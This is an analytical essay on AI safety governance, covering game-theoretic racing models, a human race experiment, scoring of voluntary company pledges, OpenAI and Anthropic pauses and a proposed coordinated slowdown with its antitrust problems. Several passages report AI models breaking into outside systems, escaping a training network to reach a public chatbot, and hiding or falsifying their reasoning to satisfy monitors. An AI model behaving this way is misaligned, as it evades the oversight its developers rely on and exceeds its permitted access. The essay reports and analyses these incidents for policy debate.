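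If the racing risk is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. If the racing risk is below roughly 12%, the assumed race cannot arise, however strong the contest is. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, though he reasonably expects a very fast takeoff to be riskier than average. Spending 0.06% of computing power on capability research is also nearly a complete stop, and it is hard to imagine any government enforcing that for almost six years. The row with a 12-month limit is probably a better guide to what a rule could do.

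When one company slows down, its rivals slow only partway, and the risk falls 27% as much as it would under a common rule. A company that copies Anthropic's planned 14-day wait while its competitors carry on probably wouldn't change the overall danger much.

Gan also finds that the White House accord doesn't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. That follows almost directly from how he built the model, so his estimate of what audits could still do is more informative. If audits led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the companies would use some of the extra safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same amount of safety research under a common rule, the risk would be about 4%. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

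Gan's other remedy is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and the companies would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But real open-source releases come late and leave things out. They also help foreign competitors, which the model doesn't account for.

### When competition leads to more safety

Competition can also have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. In its example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency can pay to train the chatbot further, and every additional batch of training data makes such accidents rarer.

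In this model the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, and it ignores their losses when it chooses how much to invest. The same incentive to take business from rivals makes Gan's companies race. Competition increases investment in whatever wins customers, which in Tsoy's market includes safety.

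But the AI provider may invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits all the agencies, but it has to bargain with each over the fee and doesn't capture the full value. Minimum safety standards raise investment at either level. They also reduce profits, so strict ones could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's model covers only everyday failures and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. He also assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, which removes one part of the safety tax. His result is reassuring about rude or careless chatbots, but we can't infer much from it about a model that could help someone make a virus, since the victims would mostly not be the travel agency's customers. In his model, the company that resembles a frontier developer may also underinvest in safety.

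### How people behave in a race

All of this assumes that companies calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people actually do by having 338 people, recruited online, play companies racing in pairs. The game resembles one in *To regulate or not* (2019), where safe developers pay a cost and move more slowly.

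In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. If the rival played Safe, a player earned 2.4 from Unsafe and 1 from Safe. If the rival played Unsafe, a player earned 2 from Unsafe and 0.6 from Safe. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied split it.

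Choosing Unsafe carried a risk of losing everything, but only for a player who won or tied. A player who always chose Unsafe faced their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe would earn about 59 each on average, and two who always chose Unsafe about 7.

People often chose Unsafe in every group. The researchers had predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would be more careful than players facing a 60% maximum, but they found no significant difference. They had also predicted that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices, but they detected no effect.

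They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to each other. When a player was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind makes players choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was only just statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the analysis ignored players' first moves. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a larger lead was estimated to raise the odds of choosing Unsafe slightly. Theory doesn't always predict that those who are behind take risks, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, finds that when rivals are only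 moderately hostile, the state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

Fernández Domingos and Han say that these patterns came from exploring the data and don't establish cause. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment doesn't show how much more careful people would be without one. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment leaves out harm to others. And online volunteers playing for small sums may not act much like the board of an AI company. Language models are no better as stand-ins. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), several models played similar races and differed in how they responded to risk, to opponents and to being ahead.

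### Where the models agree and differ

In all the racing models, a company takes more risk when getting ahead earns it more. This can happen in all of them even when every manager is sensible and fully informed, so persuading managers that the risk is real won't be enough by itself. In most of them, a company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. The main exception is the top region of the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where the danger to a company's own profits is so great that it may slow down first.

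Their disagreement about whether greater danger restrains companies comes from different assumptions about what each company expects its rival to do. Slowing down improves safety if the rival will do the same, and greater danger then gives a company more reason to slow down, but it helps very little if the rival will press on regardless. Evidence that competitors do match each other's restraint would therefore be very useful.

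Transparency has different effects in the models because companies can use what they learn in different ways. In Armstrong's model, teams choose how much safety to adopt only once, so learning that a rival is close only leads them to choose less. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can learn that a rival has slowed down and respond. A rule that reveals whether companies are keeping to an agreed pace therefore looks more promising than one that publishes how close they are to each other, at least if companies get the information quickly.

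More companies usually means more danger, but the reason depends on how the danger adds up. Gan's main version holds the industry's total danger fixed at any given pace, so as more companies join, each has a smaller share of the danger to worry about and moves faster. If each company instead adds its own danger, companies may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rose in every case he calculated.

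Competition can help or hurt safety, depending on who bears the harm from accidents. In Tsoy's paper, businesses compete on safety because they bear the losses from their own accidents. In the racing models, companies bear only part of the harm they risk but get the full benefit of a lead over their rivals.

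## Do companies keep their voluntary safety commitments?

A voluntary commitment barely changes a company's incentives in a race. No regulator fines a company for breaking one, so any penalty has to come from customers, staff, investors or politicians, though that could still be enough to matter. AI companies have made formal safety promises to governments since 2023, and their later behaviour shows how reliably they keep such promises.

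### The pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test models for dangerous abilities
- share information about risks
- protect model weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who steals them can run)
- reward outsiders who report flaws
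- label AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- use AI on big social problems

The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues. At first they applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so they didn't cover a company that was still catching up. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

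At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which centred on publishing a safety framework. Signatories mostly reported on their own progress. Before the next summit, for example, OpenAI (2025) issued an update in which it called itself a leader in AI security and listed its access controls, penetration tests and bug bounty programme.

The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. He signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine lists four layers of control that each company should have:

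1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

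This structure is sensible, and much of it resembles how banks manage risk. But the accord has no penalties and no enforcer. According to Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, it has no legal weight and only lists what companies "should" do. It also sets no standards for auditors, such as who qualifies or how much access they need, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. Because the auditor reports to the company's own board, a company could receive a damning audit without the public hearing about it.

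Trump said the companies would enforce the accord by "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. They have a motive to do so, because one company's disaster could lead to regulation of all of them, but they have no right to inspect each other. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House lunch but isn't among the six signatories, and no Chinese developer signed.

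### Scoring the companies

The best evidence on compliance concerns the 2023 commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion with their co-authors.

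The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17%. Eleven scored zero, and none got full marks. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34%.

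Individual promises varied even more:

| Promised action | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses that aren't appropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the listed types of risk | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real power | 2 |
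| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The commitments at the top of the table were mostly easy to keep. Reporting what a model can do serves much the same purpose as advertising, and all 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Some of the neglected commitments would have cost more or limited what managers could do. But cost doesn't explain everything, since half the companies showed no evidence of offering rewards for reporting flaws, which are fairly inexpensive and help the company that offers them.

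These scores could be too low, because companies got no credit for work they kept private, and most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to publish how they protect their model weights, since the details could help thieves. But each security indicator was met by at least one company, so companies must be able to disclose something useful.

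The scores could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for fairly small steps, even when something else the company did undermined them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

More importantly, the study can't show whether the pledge changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Forum members may take their promises more seriously, but they are also large developers with plenty of staff and might have done most of this without a pledge. Some commitments also made little sense for signatories that mostly don't build models.

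Companies do no better on other scorecards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave no company better than a C+ in its December 2025 safety index. A newsletter from the design firm ZURB describes a narrower assessment, in which Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers' published plans for containing an escaped model. OpenAI did best with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described its steps, while Anthropic and Meta did worst.

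The newsletter also cites a lawyer's explanation for why companies publish so little. A company that breaks a very specific promise may face a claim for deceptive marketing. So a public pledge can have some legal force, which gives companies a reason to make their pledges vague. Wang and colleagues ran into the same vagueness when they tried to decide what would count as "advancing privacy".

### How a framework allows retreat

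Safety frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments because they name dangerous capabilities and describe what the developer will do about them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

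OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are sufficient. An internal group recommends them, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The same version also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without adequate ones. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

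A decent argument for this clause is that if criminals can already get help with hacking from a rival's model, blocking the same help in ChatGPT protects few people and loses customers. The argument is much weaker for a model that might act dangerously by itself, because a second such model adds a second chance of disaster. A safety commitment should also resist competitive pressure, but this clause makes OpenAI's level of safety depend partly on its least careful competitor.

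OpenAI's Astra model shows how much discretion the wording leaves companies. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed Astra's release after early evidence that the model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did reach it, but still announced a broad release, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). This is consistent with the framework, which allows release once safeguards are good enough, though readers might reasonably have expected the word "critical" to mean a longer wait. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

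A company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic had committed to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, the world could end up less safe.

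That reasoning may be correct, and it is close to what the racing models predict for a company that slows down alone. But Anthropic could have reasoned the same way when it first made the promise, which was only valuable if it held when competitors were close behind. Five months after the change, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed break-ins by its own models. It is unclear whether the old policy would have required a pause at that point. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's position in August was that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. OpenAI, meanwhile, was rewriting its own framework, most of which dated from 2023.

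OpenAI seems to have weakened a newer promise too. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these groups get less access than Altman pledged. He thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, which requires less, and hopes they are a step towards the original pledge.

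### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in two months, which is the best evidence that companies will make real sacrifices for safety. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, with its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The second reason supports the use of frameworks, because a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance helped prompt the pause.

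The second pause was broader. On 20 September a research model in training exploited a network configuration error and reached a public chatbot on the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access. According to the Russian outlet The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI credits an automated monitor with catching the escape. The July breach began in tests on which OpenAI wasn't running its monitors, so its monitoring had improved in an important way by September.

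OpenAI then changed its procedures. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries will be hard.

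By November OpenAI had put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before public release. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI acknowledged that safety cases will slow its releases. Any research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification, and a central system called Control Room can cut off a task's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop producing output until it recovers.

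No law forced OpenAI to do any of this. But both pauses followed embarrassing failures, and a company about to sell shares has a strong interest in avoiding another breach. The pauses were also short, about three and a half weeks in total, and the first covered only part of the training. OpenAI decided when each pause was over and wrote the requirements for its new safety cases.

Anthropic has also delayed work, postponing pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by six weeks. In a statement in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. If so, it is better evidence of voluntary restraint than a pause that follows a breach.

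### What the staff think

Many employees of both companies doubt that this is enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain in tests. Many staff no longer believe such models can be released safely. Sources also reported that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

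Staff also fear that executives will put profit before safety, and several said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are. This matters for voluntary commitments because executives decide how to interpret them.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. Anthropic's first point is a good one, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from internal tests, and a promise about releases alone would not have covered them. But neither company named a condition under which it would definitely stop.

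Anonymous sources are hard to assess, and worried employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But a named researcher has said the same thing. When Marks resigned from Anthropic in September, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He believes companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right, a manager can sincerely share the worry and sign every pledge but still keep building.

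### How much a pledge can do

Pledges are quick to make. Six companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei called for pacing. Congress has several AI bills in circulation but no clear agreement on what a law should include, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Pledges also let the people who know the systems best test a practice before it becomes compulsory. If the practice proves useless, a company can drop it without waiting for Congress to change the law.

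A voluntary pledge can later serve as a draft for law, and the accord itself raises the possibility of codifying its measures. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company's practices fit California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. It applies relevant parts of the voluntary Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties, but not everything carries over. Its risk process covers models that OpenAI has released, but internal models only in some cases, and the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

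Pledges can also hinder legislation. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules, and Trump promised on the day he signed it never to "stifle the growth" of AI, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A politician who wants to avoid regulating can cite the pledge as proof that the companies are already dealing with the problem. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed a voluntary model-sharing scheme that Trump created in June, but told CGTN (2026) that voluntary frameworks "are not enough". Amodei also wants binding rules, although his company has signed most of the pledges.

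Companies have sometimes kept safety pledges when doing so was expensive, so critics go a little too far when they argue that pledges bind companies only while they are cheap. OpenAI's pauses were costly, and Anthropic lost business with the US Defense Department earlier this year after refusing a request on safety grounds. However, Anthropic's refusal had little effect on what the military could get. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

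A better criticism is that companies keep promises when the potential loss is limited. OpenAI could stop for 11 days and know roughly what it would lose. Anthropic's old promise to pause until it could control its models had no such limit, since the necessary research might take years, and the company withdrew the promise before it had to honour it. Gan's common rule would require a much larger sacrifice than any company has made to keep a voluntary promise. Even with the delay capped at 12 months, the wait would be about 15 times as long as OpenAI's two pauses combined.

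Better wording would help with the smaller promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that a pledge should define exactly what fulfils it, apply only to companies it makes sense for, and require each signatory to publish what it has done, perhaps after six months. The accord could adopt all of this without a new law. These changes would make broken promises easier to spot, but they wouldn't make a burdensome promise easier to keep while competitors carry on. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI similarly cites what it lost through its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be cautious without losing ground to its rivals.

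## Can rival companies agree to slow down together?

A company that slows down alone mostly loses its lead to a rival, so the natural remedy is for the leading companies to slow down together. Amodei proposed this on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances. The United States and its allies would also seek an understanding with authoritarian governments such as China's. Amodei writes that these steps needn't happen in strict order, and Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

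### What the companies and their staff want

Under this plan, companies would keep training models, and evaluators would confirm that the companies had taken enough time to align and safeguard each one. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone very well, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. They also increasingly help build their successors, which he says has made progress drastically faster since about this summer. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical capability levels, could greatly reduce the risk.

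This argument works better for alignment research than for law. Legislators could have used three more years to write rules, even if the models of 2023 were primitive.

Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. After the Hugging Face breach, he had already told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Musk replied "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work, as Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of companies control the technology, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier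 AI development slow down?*. None of these replies included a speed, a threshold or a date.

The staff petition from late July is similarly cautious. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories from frontier developers and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Fortune (2026) quotes the signatories' view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but left open when anyone should use them to slow down. That probably made the petition easier for two competing companies to endorse.

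### What an agreement needs

Companies have to agree in advance on what would make them slow down, what would let them speed up again, and who decides. Each company now sets its own thresholds, so the same model could count as critically dangerous at one company and acceptable at another. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, calls for common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents. Amodei's November essay goes further and proposes that a qualified government agency set capability thresholds and block any model that crosses one without a matching improvement in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power but gives no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

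Companies that agree to slow down need a way to see whether their rivals are complying. Anthropic says it moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. The blogger accepts that some delay happened, because Anthropic also mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to hold back its own model would want better evidence. Looking at data centres from outside won't supply it, since The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could help if rivals quickly learn what they find.

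If one company breaks the agreement, the simplest response is for the others to start racing again. The threat of this gives each company a reason to comply, but carrying it out brings back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. A fine would be better, but private companies have no power to fine each other. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up.

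An agreement to slow down is hard to keep if companies outside it don't slow down too. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) estimates that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the leaders halved their speed, a company four months behind that carried on at full speed would catch up in eight months. The leaders would then have to let it pass them or abandon the agreement. For American companies, Amodei proposes regulation that "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*). For Chinese companies, he relies largely on export controls to keep them behind while governments negotiate.

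### Existing designs

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out the most detailed scheme, called coordinated pausing, in 2023. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, summarises how it works:

1. Developers or evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models.
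4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the model meets safety thresholds that the companies set beforehand.

This scheme is much easier for companies to accept than a fixed slowdown, because they lose nothing until somebody finds a danger. It also makes honest testing less risky. If a company finds a problem, rivals with similar models have to stop too, whereas today they would continue. But "similar models" will be hard to define, and a company whose model passed its tests will be tempted to argue that its model is different.

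OpenAI took another approach in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would end the race at its most dangerous point without requiring every company to stop. However, OpenAI would have to judge that a competitor was both trustworthy and close to building AGI, and its managers have every incentive to conclude otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic have each endorsed a petition stating that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but the two are still competing hard.

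The Frontier Model Forum asks less of its members, who don't have to slow down. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one company discovers a new kind of jailbreak, the others can fix the same weakness before criminals find it. The forum could also be useful in a slowdown, because coordinated pausing depends on companies telling each other promptly about failed tests.

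In July, Google DeepMind called for an industry-wide standards body for frontier AI, and Hassabis linked that idea to Amodei's plan. Such a body could write the shared tests and thresholds and revise them faster than Congress can amend a law. It couldn't enforce its standards on its own, but a government, insurer or large customer could require developers to follow them.

### Why a pact might be illegal

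US competition (antitrust) law is a serious obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so a court first looks for an agreement. A company that decides on its own to pause has not made one, even if it decides after seeing a rival pause.

If there is an agreement, the court will usually judge it under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", so the court won't listen to any justification for them. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example. Felstead warns that a promise to stop developing and releasing products looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

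Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies could reply that the harm they fear is far larger and would fall on people who never bought anything from them. They might win, but only after years of litigation, and a company that loses pays three times the damage it caused.

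Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. The complaint is based on the companies' public statements supporting pacing. Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a conspiracy, so the case may well fail, but it still gives company lawyers a reason to tell executives to say less.

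A working agreement would give plaintiffs much better evidence because, as Felstead observes, the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists. One partial solution is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. This arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

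Suspicion is reasonable because a good safety pact and a cartel can give companies the same incentives. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two companies earned more if both adopted a safety measure than if both skipped it. Two companies fixing their prices could face exactly the same payoffs. A court would have to find out whether the extra profit came from fewer accidents or from customers paying more for older models.

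Companies take less antitrust risk when they share safety information or write standards together, because each remains free to decide what it builds and when it sells it. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can also abuse the standards process. In the 1980s makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards association's annual meeting with new members, who voted 394 to 390 against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court let a verdict against one of the steel companies stand.

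European law raises similar concerns. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it expressly mentions limits on technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The prohibition covers agreements to hold back a dangerous technology, as AI companies would be doing, as well as a protective one like exhaust cleaning.

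The same article allows a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions. It must improve products or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition. A narrow pause might meet these conditions. The Commission's 2023 guidelines accept some benefits to society at large, such as cleaner air, if the people who benefit are largely the customers. A lower risk of disaster could plausibly qualify, because so many people use AI. The guidelines treat safety standards more favorably, especially if anyone can help write them and companies can choose whether to follow them. A binding slowdown would not give companies that choice.

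| Arrangement | Would it restrain a company whose rivals want to race? | Risk under US antitrust law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Hardly | Low |
| Companies share technical information about threats | No | Low |
| Each company has a contract with the same auditor | Partly | Moderate |
| Companies sign a pausing agreement | Yes, while it lasts | High |
| A law makes every developer pause at a set threshold | Yes | Very low |

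The legal ratings mostly follow Felstead's analysis. Among private arrangements, those that would restrain companies most are also the riskiest to sign.

### Guidance, exemption or mandate

Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but the industry seems to have wanted more. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

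Enforcers reacted coolly. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law had room for safety cooperation and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two prominent enforcers from the Biden administration, also saw no need for an exemption, and nor did OpenAI. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk.

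Lehane is probably right that rival companies are allowed to discuss safety. But that doesn't mean they are allowed to agree to limit how fast they develop AI, and much of the reassurance from officials covers only discussion.

Official guidance could narrow this gap. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 legal paper, quotes Anthropic asking regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. An earlier Lawfare article proposes that antitrust agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a proposed plan. None of this binds state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so the consumers' lawsuit could go ahead regardless of what Woodward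 said.

Congress could exempt such an agreement from antitrust law. It has passed limited exemptions before, including one in a 2015 law for companies that share information about cyber threats. But an exemption only allows companies to cooperate. A developer that preferred to race could still refuse to join, and the companies that did join would still lack a good way to punish any that left.

A law that made every frontier developer stop at a given threshold would solve both problems, because companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though in June he thought it was the least likely in the near term. Amodei also says he would prefer regulation. The strongest argument for an exemption is therefore that it could serve as a stopgap while Congress debates the law.

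### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Many critics think the companies asking for a slowdown mainly want to protect themselves. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes a strategy of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. A large company can pay for an audit much more easily than a start-up can. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

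The leading AI companies could gain from a slowdown even if it hurt no start-ups. According to Townhall, Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025, and OpenAI is on course to lose about $14 billion this year. If every company agreed to train new models less often, each could spend less and earn money from its existing models for longer.

Amodei replied to the general charge in August, before he published his plan. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". His November proposals fit that description fairly well. They would apply only to frontier companies and would leave those companies liable for the harm they cause. Slowing the leaders would also help smaller companies catch up, which a company seeking a monopoly would not normally want.

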